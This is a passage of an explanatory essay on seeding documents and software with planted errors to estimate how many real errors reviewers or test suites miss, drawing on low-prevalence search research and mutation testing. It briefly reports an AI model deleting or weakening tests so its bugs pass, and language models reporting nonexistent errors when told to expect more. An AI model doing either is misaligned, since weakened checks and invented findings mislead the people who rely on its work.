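For human reviewers, a reasonable policy is to announce that some documents may contain planted errors, without saying which documents or what kind of error. The announcement may make everyone more careful. Mills's formula still works if the catch rates for planted and natural errors rise together, although neither rate will then describe an ordinary review. But if reviewers start hunting for planted errors in particular, they will catch more of those and no more of the natural ones, and the estimate will make the document seem cleaner than it is. This is a realistic worry,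 given the difference between open and secret tagging on the Pacific tuna boats.

Feedback is useful for training. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), paid workers drew boxes around objects in images, and they missed more when an image contained many objects. Of the standard methods tested for improving quality, only visible known-answer questions with regular feedback on accuracy improved the work. But workers who learn from the feedback no longer have their original miss rate, so an organizer who wants both training and measurement should measure first and use a separate set of errors for each.

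### Recording and removing the errors

The record should contain the original text, the replacement, the exact position, the type of error and an explanation of why it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also ask the model to quote any passage that the change contradicts. The organizer needs all this to score the review, because a reviewer may point to the contradicted passage instead of the altered one.

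The safest arrangement is to plant errors only in a copy and never publish that copy or use it for anything but the review. Reviewers' corrections of natural errors then go into the clean original one at a time. If that is impractical, the organizer has to restore every planted passage from the record, including those that reviewers corrected, because a correction may not match the original wording. A line-by-line comparison with the original should then show only the corrections the team meant to keep.

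A planted error that escapes can do more harm than an ordinary one because someone designed it to be hard to notice. A wrong dose in a medical guideline or a security flaw in released software would be especially serious. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the model deletes or weakens the tests that would catch its bugs. This is useful for training in a sealed copy of the software, but in a live program the bug would pass the team's checks.

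Altered papers can also hurt their authors. A referee who catches a planted error may recommend rejecting the paper because of it, so an editor should not base a decision on a review of the altered copy. When researchers release altered papers publicly, as Xi and colleagues did, someone may mistake one for the original and attribute the planted error to its authors. A clear label in the file name and on every page would prevent most such mistakes, but the organizer would have to remove it from the copies that reviewers see.

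## Choosing how often to plant errors

An organizer needs about 100 planted errors to estimate a catch rate reasonably precisely. Suppose they go into a document of 200 paragraphs with four natural errors, and no paragraph gets more than one error. Prevalence, the share of paragraphs with an error, rises from 2% to 52%. People miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common, so the measured miss rate will probably be lower than in an ordinary review. Planting only four errors would raise prevalence to only 4%, but four errors are far too few to estimate a rate.

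People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes another experiment, in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. They missed about 20% when 20 of 40 bags contained a weapon, and about 40% when 20 of 1,000 bags did.

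Mills's estimate can still be accurate despite this, as it can when an announcement makes reviewers more careful, but a journal that wants to know how many errors its referees miss in ordinary papers will get too low a number.

### A stricter standard and a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, attribute the effect to two changes. When targets become rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner on pictures in which they have found nothing. In the experiment, people's standard of evidence and the time they took to answer "no" both changed with prevalence, while their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed the same. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture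 as targets become rarer, which supports the idea that they give up sooner.

*Signal detection theory* separates the ability to recognize an error from the willingness to report one. Suppose each passage gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it seems. For sound passages these impressions follow a bell curve, and for passages with errors they follow a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The reviewer reports every passage whose impression lies above some cutoff. The *criterion*, c, is the distance of that cutoff from the midpoint between the peaks, so a higher criterion is a stricter standard. Then

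miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table shows what happens to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5 who reads 1,000 passages, ten of which contain errors.

| | Criterion 0 | Criterion 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 11% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 11% | 2% |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| False alarms, out of 990 sound passages | 105 | 20 |

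With the stricter criterion, the reviewer misses three times as many errors but is no worse at recognizing them. The criterion is sensible if missed errors and false alarms are equally harmful, because the total number of wrong decisions falls from about 106 to 23. Ambiguous evidence of an error is weaker when errors are rare, just as, in Scientific American's example, a glimpse of light brown fur is weaker evidence of a lion in a local park than in the Serengeti. The stricter criterion is a poor choice when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

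*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people's criterion stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts. The researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that met their conditions.

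The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they were right, which repeatedly showed them how rare the targets were. Without such feedback, people sometimes become less strict about what counts as a target. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) cites a study by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted colored patches into blue and purple. As blue patches became rare, people called more of the ambiguous ones blue. Reviewers of documents seldom learn immediately whether they were right, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. But the effect can occur without feedback. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people who got no feedback and could not change their answers missed 10% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%.

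### Each type of error has its own prevalence

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner also had people search for several kinds of target at once. Targets in general were common, but people missed a larger share of the rarer kinds: 11% of the kind that appeared in 44% of the pictures, 25% of the kind that appeared in 10%, and 52% of the kind that appeared in 1%.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that planted targets work the same way. Students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs, and each target appeared in 10% of the displays. The researchers then scattered 50 extra displays with known targets among 150 ordinary ones. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students caught more of that letter in the ordinary displays, but no more of the other one. In a version with eye tracking, four-fifths of the extra displays contained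 the same letter, and students tended to look first at shapes that resembled it.

An organizer who plants wrong totals and misspelled names will therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong totals and misspelled names. If the natural errors are mostly of other types, the catch rate rises only for planted errors, and the detectability ratio falls. In the mixed search, people caught 89% of the most common kind of target and 48% of the rarest. If reviewers caught planted errors at the first rate and natural errors at the second, the ratio would be 0.54, and Mills's formula would estimate the number of remaining natural errors at only about a ninth of its true value.

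This is another reason to plant each type of error in proportion to how often it occurs naturally. But the worst errors may be so rare that the planted set would then contain hardly any of them. *Relative Prevalence*, a study of baggage searches, notes that passengers often leave razor blades in their bags but hardly ever explosives.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied extremely rare targets using data from millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in 27% of their appearances. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the rate was 92%. Prevalence may not explain all of this difference, because players also had less practice at recognizing the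 rare items.

### Hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff argue that in many of these misses, people see the target but press "no" out of habit. After hundreds of nearly identical decisions, they may press it just as they notice something. Twenty young adults searched for a tool among toys, birds, clothes, fruits and vegetables, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. At 50%, 10% and 2% prevalence, this half missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the targets before corrections, and 4%, 10% and 10% after. About 94% of the corrections changed a "no" to a "yes".

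Rich and colleagues replied in 2008 that this explanation depends on the search. Making people wait before answering removed the effect when they looked for a horizontal line among vertical ones, but not when they looked for a T among Ls, apparently because they were ending that search too early. If the first explanation were the whole story, organizers could almost ignore the effect, since a reviewer who writes a report has plenty of time to add to it.

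Later work mostly supports Rich and colleagues. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that in difficult searches the effect persists even when people can correct their answers or have to confirm them. Kosovicheva and colleagues showed people road clips lasting a third of a second. People missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when half did, and letting them correct their answers did not remove the difference. Finding a faulty step in an argument is surely closer to a difficult search than to spotting a horizontal line.

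### Cancers planted in a clinic

The best evidence about experts at work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The researchers planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in the normal work of a Boston hospital's breast-screening service, one or two a week for nine months. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognizing a planted one. Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half of the cases were cancers.

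The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Their false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because the researchers chose cases of varying difficulty, including some that radiologists had originally passed as normal.

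The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The researchers say they could not raise prevalence to 50% in the clinic without the radiologists noticing, and that reading thousands of normal mammograms in the laboratory would have taken far too long. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they thought a real patient was involved. But people may look harder when they know they are being tested, which could account for some of the difference of 18 percentage points. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people improved their detection of targets without reducing the low-prevalence effect.

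In a 2003 laboratory study that seems to contradict this one, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. But they measured how well radiologists could separate diseased from healthy cases across all possible criteria, and that measure does not change when only the criterion moves. A 2008 reanalysis found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence.

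Sparse planting requires many items. In the clinic study, the 50 planted cancers raised prevalence from about 0.3% to 1%, which implies that they were spread over roughly 7,000 mammograms. In general, planting S errors while raising prevalence by r takes about S/r items, here 50/0.007. Even with 50 planted cancers, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 18% to 45%. Planting 100 errors while raising prevalence by only one percentage point takes 10,000 items. A publisher or a large software team might have that many, but a single document does not.

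### Test images in airport X-rays

Airports routinely plant targets through *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine adds a realistic fake image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger explain that screeners see a message when they find a test image and when they miss one. They also see a message when they raise an alarm on a bag without a test image, so they know that the threat may be real. Maguire and Dunn evaluated the technique for checked baggage on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

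Becker and colleagues report that many countries require these images. Supervisors use the results to monitor individual screeners, and those whose monthly performance falls below a standard must take more training. The images also seem to keep screeners alert. Catchpole and colleagues found that detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging.

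Including test images changes the miss rate being measured, but every shift includes them, so the measured rate is also the miss rate in ordinary work. The same would be true at a journal that permanently planted an error in one of every 20 manuscripts. Test images still protect only against threats that resemble them, and outsiders cannot check how well they work because US performance data are classified.

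### Attempts to reduce the effect

If reviewers were equally alert at every prevalence, organizers could plant as many errors as they liked. Psychologists have tried to keep people equally alert when targets are rare, mostly without success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only attempt that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which half of the pictures contained a target and people received feedback. People then missed fewer of the rare targets but raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe add that the benefit of a burst fades over a few dozen pictures.

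Chen and Howe therefore planted targets throughout the search. They wanted to know whether this would be a better use of radiologists' time than the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. In their experiments, one person read each image instead of two, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target. This raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. They announced the extra images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

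In the first experiment, with letters hidden in visual noise, the odds were about 9 to 1 that people caught more targets than under double reading and 6 to 1 that they raised more false alarms. The odds that sensitivity had improved were only about 3 to 1. A second experiment with more realistic "tumors" gave similar results, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Although the workload was equal in number of images, people took longer to decide that an image was clear (23 seconds, compared with 14 under double reading).

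Changing the question can remove the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Taylor and colleagues asked people which object in each picture most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. The effect disappeared, but people now picked an object in every picture, including the great majority that contained no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step that asked people whether the object they had picked was a target, and the effect returned in that step.

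*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports two other remedies, one of which is to mislead people about how well they are doing. A workplace that wants its reviewers to trust it could not do that for long. Warning people is no substitute, because when Kosovicheva and colleagues told some participants about the effect beforehand, those participants still missed more of the rarer hazards.

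Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose mind wandering as a third cause. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls at either 10% or 50% prevalence, and followed a quarter of the displays with a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. It can't be the only cause, though, because people took longer to answer "no" when their minds wandered, whereas low prevalence makes people answer "no" faster.

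### Prose, code and language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from pictures. The publications that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, but no prose or code. The closest experiment to reading a long document may be *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, in which people searched continuously for 7 to 15 minutes. They missed more of the rare targets and were slower to find them. Their false alarms did not change with prevalence, whereas a shift in the criterion would have changed them. However, there were so few that a small change would have been hard to see.

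There are good reasons to expect the effect in prose and code. A reviewer who has read 40 clean pages has good reason to doubt a vague suspicion on page 41, and skimming is a form of giving up early. But the effect could be weaker in reading than in these searches, because a reader has to go through most of the sentences to follow the argument, can return to a passage, and doesn't press "no" after each sentence.

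Documents can also contain many errors, whereas most of these pictures contained at most one target. One cause of missed tumors that Fleck and Mitroff list is "satisfaction of search," the tendency to overlook a second abnormality after finding a first. A reviewer who has found ten planted errors in a paper may feel that the job is done and so miss natural errors. Dense planting could therefore raise the miss rate instead of lowering it. Until someone runs the experiment with documents, an organizer cannot assume that the bias has the same direction or size as in pictures.

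Unlike a human reviewer, a language model that starts each document afresh has no memory of a long run of clean ones, so it has no obvious reason to become less alert. But it does respond to what the instructions tell it to expect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven language errors. The instructions stated an exact number of errors, sometimes two too low and sometimes two too high.

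The two stated numbers differed by four. The number of errors that the four GPT and Claude models reported differed by 3.3 to 3.7, or 82–94% of that gap. For the two Gemini models it differed by only about 0.2, but those models reported too few errors under every instruction. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the instructions gave no number. When the instructions gave the number as six, it reported the same error and five that did not exist.

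Telling the models the correct number of errors raised their score for reporting that number by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. An organizer should therefore never tell an AI reviewer how many errors to expect, and should give credit only for reports that identify a planted error. A stated number that is too high could also lead reviewers to invent errors, which would distort the estimate because they count as natural errors until someone checks them.

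### Planting at several rates

An organizer who cannot plant errors sparsely enough can try to calculate the ordinary miss rate from a dense test. One dense test is enough if prevalence changes only the reviewer's criterion. The test measures sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate in ordinary work shows how strict the reviewer is there, because nearly all ordinary material is sound. Fleck and Mitroff's figures fit this well. At 50% prevalence, people who could not correct their answers missed 10% of the targets and had a false-alarm rate of 0.70%, which gives a sensitivity of 3.74. At 2% prevalence, their false-alarm rate was 0.06%. With the same sensitivity, they would miss 31%, which matches the share they actually missed. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since 0.06% is only about six false alarms.

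The same calculation fails for the mammograms. From the laboratory results and the clinic's false-alarm rate, it predicts that the radiologists would miss 17% of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. Perhaps they stopped searching sooner in the clinic, or tried harder in the laboratory.

A safer design is to plant errors at several rates and see how the miss rate changes. Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relationship in their game data. If the miss rate follows such a curve, it rises by the same number of percentage points each time prevalence halves. The table tests this by predicting the miss rate at each experiment's lowest prevalence from the miss rates at its two higher ones.

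| Experiment | Missed at the two higher prevalences | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, one kind of target | 7% at 50%, 16% at 10% | 29% at 1% | 30% |
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, mixed targets | 11% at 44%, 25% at 10% | 47% at 1% | 52% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% at 50%, 19% at 10% | 28% at 2% | 31% |

The predictions are close, though all slightly low. Extending a straight line in prevalence itself is much less accurate. For the first experiment, it gives a miss rate of 18%, but the observed rate was 30%. Caruso and colleagues describe the shift in the criterion as roughly linear in prevalence, but most of the low-prevalence conditions in their data lay between 2% and 5%, which is too narrow a range to determine the shape of the curve.

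Suppose that about 2% of a publisher's paragraphs contain a natural error, and that the organizer obtains these results:

| Total prevalence | Paragraphs | Planted errors | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 48 | 5 | 10% |
| 10% | 500 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 4% | 2,000 | 40 | 10 | 25% |

Overall, the reviewers missed 23 of 128 planted errors, or 18%. Extending the logarithmic curve to 2% prevalence gives a miss rate of about 29%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 44%. If reviewers found 30 natural errors in ordinary work, about seven more would remain at the 18% miss rate, and about 12 at the 29% rate. Both estimates assume that planted and natural errors are equally easy to catch when they are equally common.

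Most of the paragraphs belong in the sparsest batch because it is closest to ordinary work. On its own, that batch gives a miss rate of 25% with an interval of about 13% to 41%, so the extrapolation does not make the estimate more precise. The denser batches need few paragraphs, and they show how much to add to the miss rate for the remaining difference in prevalence.

The batches should have the same mix of error types, and different reviewers should get them in different orders. Reviewers also need time to adjust to each rate, so Becker and colleagues began each part of their first experiment with 50 practice displays. Telling reviewers the rate is not an adequate substitute, because expectations from experience affect a search differently from expectations from instructions, as *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes.

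The organizer also has to guess the natural prevalence, because it depends on the unknown number of natural errors. The guess can be rough. If the true figure were 1% instead of 2%, the estimated miss rate would rise by only four percentage points, to 33%. The organizer can also use a first estimate of the number of natural errors to improve the guess, then repeat the calculation.

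## Whether artificial program faults behave like real ones

Mills's formula works only if reviewers catch planted and natural errors at the same rate. Software researchers have tested such assumptions the longest, because many of their experiments use artificial faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) report in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that about 19% of software-testing studies rely on mutants (program versions with artificial faults).

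The reviewer in these experiments is usually a *test suite*, a set of tests that each run the program on some input and check the result. A suite catches a fault if at least one test fails. The share of mutants it catches is its *mutation score*.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Mutants are generally not representative of real faults in the sense of looking like them. Gay and Salahirad (2023) point out in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* that a mutant tends to be a simple change to one line, while a real fault often affects several lines and takes a complex change to fix. In a study at Google, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) found that the median fix for a high-priority bug affected about 46 lines and three files, although some of those lines may have been unrelated to the bug.

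The claim may instead be about *coupling*. A real fault is coupled to a set of mutants if tests that detect those mutants also detect the fault. Programmers rely on coupling when they improve a test suite by adding tests until it catches every mutant. The suite should then catch the coupled faults too, even though nobody knows what they are.

Estimating how many faults remain requires a suite to catch the same share of real faults as of mutants, which coupling does not guarantee. Suppose a program has ten real faults, each coupled to one mutant that is just as hard to catch, and 90 other mutants that are easy to catch. If a suite catches all the easy mutants, one of the hard ones and the real fault coupled to it, it has caught 91% of the mutants but only 10% of the real faults. Mills's formula would then imply that almost no real faults remain, although nine do.

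Equal catch rates are also possible without coupling. If a suite happens to catch 60% of the mutants and 60% of the real faults, the formula gives the right answer even if the two kinds are unrelated. Writing more tests to catch the remaining mutants would then be a poor way to find the remaining faults.

### Catch rates in eight C programs

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, directly compared how often tests caught artificial and real faults. Their only program with real faults was Space, 5,905 lines of C from the European Space Agency. It had 38 known faults, most of which programmers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven programs, known as the Siemens suite, had between 137 and 513 lines. Ten people had planted faults in these programs by hand, trying to make the faults as realistic as possible.

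Andrews and colleagues made mutants of all eight programs with the same set of rules, which included replacing an operator and deleting a statement. For each program, they drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from a large pool and calculated the share of faults and the share of mutants that each suite caught. They left out mutants that no test in the pool caught, assuming they were equivalent to the original program. The table shows the average catch rates.

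| Program | Faults | Origin of the faults | Faults caught | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 | real | 77% | 75% |
| Printtokens2 | 10 | planted by hand | 93% | 99% |
| Totinfo | 23 | planted by hand | 89% | 99% |
| Tcas | 41 | planted by hand | 79% | 90% |
| Replace | 32 | planted by hand | 67% | 93% |
| Schedule | 9 | planted by hand | 66% | 96% |
| Schedule2 | 10 | planted by hand | 63% | 96% |
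| Printtokens | 7 | planted by hand | 63% | 97% |

In Space, the mutants were good stand-ins for the real faults on average. A typical suite found 29 of the 38 real faults. With a 75% catch rate for mutants, Mills's formula estimates a total of just under 39 faults, which would mean the suite missed about ten, when it actually missed nine.

The match was looser for individual suites. The middle 80% of suites caught between 71% and 82% of the real faults, but the full range was 53% to 97%. For mutants, the full range was only 65% to 82%. The worst suite found 20 real faults and missed 18. Since every suite caught at least 65% of the mutants, the formula would have estimated that 11 or fewer real faults remained.

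Hand-planted faults were caught less often than mutants in all seven Siemens programs, by 22 percentage points on average. Suppose an organizer plants faults like those in Replace, one of the seven programs, but the natural faults are as easy to catch as the mutants. Then 67% of the planted faults and 93% of the natural ones are caught, and the formula overestimates the number of remaining faults more than sixfold.

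About half of this difference seems to come from how the Siemens faults were filtered, rather than from people naturally planting difficult faults. Andrews and colleagues note that the makers of the Siemens faults discarded about 38% of their original set because at least 350 tests caught each of them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. A suite of 100 tests would catch nearly all of the discarded easy faults, so putting those back would raise the average catch rate for hand-planted faults from 74% to roughly 86%, still below the 96% for mutants.

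The comparison between hand-planted and real faults is also indirect, because no program had both. Space is more than ten times as long as any of the Siemens programs, and its mutants were harder to catch than the Siemens mutants. The finding that mutants and real faults are caught at similar rates is based on 38 faults in one program, and Andrews and colleagues called for others to repeat the study.

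### How many real faults are coupled to mutants

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used far more material, but they studied coupling instead of comparing catch rates. They collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines, and made 230,000 mutants. Each fault had at least one test that the developers had written or strengthened to expose it. The researchers counted a fault as coupled if such a test also caught a mutant that the developers' other tests had missed. They found that 262 of the faults (73%) were coupled.

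A test can catch a mutant only if it runs the altered line, so a new test that runs previously untested lines is likely to catch some mutants there, whether or not they resemble the real fault. To control for this, Just and colleagues looked at *statement coverage*, the share of a program's statements that a suite runs. They compared 480 pairs of suites that differed only in one fault-exposing test. In 222 pairs, this test increased coverage. It caught additional mutants in 94% of those pairs, with an average of 28 across all 222. In the other 258 pairs, the test ran no new statements but still caught additional mutants 59% of the time, though only two on average.

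They also used automatic test generators to produce 35,141 test suites. For each of 194 real faults, they compared the suites that caught the fault with the suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the faults. Coverage alone therefore does not explain the connection between catching mutants and catching real faults.

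Just and colleagues judged that better mutation operators could have produced a suitable mutant for 32 of the 95 faults that were not coupled to any mutant. In one of the 32, the program searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. The researchers saw no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong or incomplete algorithm, and the fix was to rewrite or modify it. In seven of the 63, the program contained code that should not have been there. A few involved the limits of computer arithmetic. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero, but a computer can round the product of two very small nonzero numbers to zero.

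Three later studies measured coupling again. Petrović and colleagues made nearly 400,000 mutants for 1,502 high-priority bugs. They also had records of almost 15 million mutants that Google's system had generated since 2014, which they used to study how programmers respond to mutants. Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022), in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults*, used version 2.0 of Defects4J, the public collection that grew out of the 357 Java faults. Gay and Salahirad generated 32,002 mutants by applying 31 mutation operators to the lines that programmers had changed to fix 144 of the Defects4J faults.

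| Study | Real faults | Share coupled | What counts as coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | 357 | 73% | a test that exposes the fault also catches a mutant that the other tests missed |
| Petrović and colleagues | 1,502 | 70% | only the tests that expose the bug catch the mutant |
| Laurent and colleagues | 337 | 81% | at least one mutant from either of two tools is coupled to the fault |
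| Gay and Salahirad | 144 | 51% | the mutant makes exactly the same tests fail, for the same reasons |

Gay and Salahirad's figure is probably lower because their definition is stricter. Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of their uncoupled bugs and, like Just and colleagues, found no suitable operator for about half of them. They concluded that mutants can help programmers check whether they have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they have chosen the right one.

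These percentages are shares of *faults*. A fault counts if at least one mutant is coupled to it, so making more mutants can only raise the percentage. The share of *mutants* coupled to a real fault is much smaller, and was below 4% for every operator that Laurent and colleagues used. In Gay and Salahirad's study, all the mutants were in lines that the fix had changed, yet only about 10% had exactly the same effect on the tests as the real fault. Another 21% did not compile, and 18% went undetected. An organizer who plants mutants at random will therefore mostly plant changes that behave unlike any known fault in the program.

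None of the four studies gives a detectability ratio. The developers wrote the fault-exposing tests in response to the faults, so a suite with those tests catches all the known faults, and the same suite without them catches none. In Gay and Salahirad's data, the developers' tests caught every real fault and about 77% of the mutants that compiled, but that difference shows only that they had written tests for the real faults. To compare catch rates fairly, researchers need tests written without either kind of fault in mind, like the random suites Andrews and colleagues drew.

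### The dispute over suite size

A large test suite usually catches more mutants and more real faults than a small one. When researchers compare suites of different sizes, the two catch rates will therefore rise together even if mutants and real faults have nothing else in common. Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for suite size.

Papadakis and colleagues controlled for test suite size, using 231 of the Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 suites of random sizes and 10,000 at each of several fixed sizes, and calculated the correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it caught the fault. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when sizes varied, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when size was fixed. Namin and Kakarla had also found a weak correlation in 2011, using the same program and faults as Andrews and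 colleagues but a different mutation tool.

Papadakis and colleagues nevertheless found mutants useful for choosing among test suites. For about two thirds of the faults, a high mutation score significantly improved a suite's chance of catching the fault when suite size was held constant. For those faults, suites in the top tenth by mutation score were more likely to catch the fault than random suites of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs.

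Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, replied that the low correlations were largely a product of the method. Four of them had also worked on the 2014 study. They argued that random suites of a fixed size are unrealistic, because programmers don't set out to write a certain number of tests. They also argued that the correlation cannot reach 1, because a suite either catches a given fault or doesn't. If mutation scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is about 0.80 when half of the suites catch the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% of them do.

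In one example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests catch the fault. A suite made of a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. For suites of that size, the correlation between mutation score and catching the fault can be at most 0.56, and the observed correlation was 0.31. With a fifth of the tests, almost every suite catches the fault, so there are hardly any suites that miss it for the mutation score to predict, and the observed correlation was only 0.12.

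Chen and colleagues also describe a fault, caught by only one of the available tests, for which fixing the size raised the correlation. The correlation was 0.39 with mixed sizes and between 0.57 and 0.70 with fixed ones. If size were the main reason for the correlation, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for this fault too.

Their objection is convincing for the figures of 0.05 to 0.20, since a correlation of 0.2 may be fairly strong if the maximum is 0.3. They also selected tests more realistically, adding one only if it caught a new mutant, and the resulting suites were more likely to catch real faults than random suites of the same size. But this doesn't show how well a suite's mutation score predicts its catch rate for real faults.

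In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the question with more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 faulty Java methods. They found little evidence that suite size explains the correlation. When the models wrote tests from correct code, mutation scores helped show which models' tests were better at catching real bugs. Mutation scores cannot be used when the code given to the model already contains the bug, because mutation testing starts from tests that the program passes and would therefore exclude the tests that expose the bug.

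The dispute is about the correlation between mutant detection and real-fault detection, but an estimate of how many faults remain depends on the ratio of the two detection rates. Suppose four test suites catch 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the mutants, and 30%, 35%, 40% and 45% of the real faults. The correlation is perfect, but each suite catches real faults at half the rate it catches mutants, a detectability ratio of 0.5. For the suite that catches 80% of the mutants, Mills's formula puts the number of remaining real faults at a sixth of its true value. Conversely, if every suite catches about 75% of both kinds and the small differences between suites are due to luck, the correlation is zero and the formula works well.

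### How closely a mutant can match a fault

Papadakis and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the large number of mutants that have nothing to do with the real fault. They measured similarity with the *Ochiai coefficient*. If a tests catch the mutant, b tests catch the real fault and k tests catch both, the coefficient is

k/√(ab)

The coefficient is 1 if exactly the same tests catch the fault and the mutant, and 0 if no test catches both. If four tests catch the fault, and the same four and 96 others catch the mutant, the coefficient is 4/√(100 × 4) = 0.2, which is low because the mutant is much easier to catch. About 1% of the mutants had a coefficient above 0.5.

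That figure is weaker evidence against planted errors than it sounds, because a low coefficient does not show that the catch rates differ. Two faults in different parts of a program can be equally hard to catch and still have a coefficient of 0 if different tests catch them. A high coefficient does show that the rates are similar, since k cannot be larger than a or b. With a coefficient of 0.9, the number of tests that catch the mutant and the number that catch the fault can differ by at most about 23%.

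For half of the faults, the most similar mutant had a coefficient of at least 0.9. So a close match often exists, but an organizer cannot identify it in advance without knowing the real fault.

Language models may produce a higher share of mutants that closely match real faults. Wang (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared mutants from language models with those from older methods on 851 real Java bugs. The models' mutants were more varied, behaved more like the real bugs, and improved the detection of real bugs by a factor of 1.75. But more of them were unusable. The share that did not compile was 33 percentage points higher, the share of duplicates 9 points higher, and the share of equivalent mutants 4 points higher.

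Newer work has focused on improving these mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures how closely they resemble real bugs in three ways: whether the tests that expose a real bug also catch the mutants, what share of the mutants are coupled to real bugs, and the Ochiai coefficient. All three measure whether the same tests catch both, so a model's mutants could improve on all of them and still be easier to catch, on average, than real bugs. The bugs may also have been in a model's training data, because Defects4J has been public for more than a decade. Mutants that closely match its faults may partly reflect memorization, and the model might do less well on a new program.

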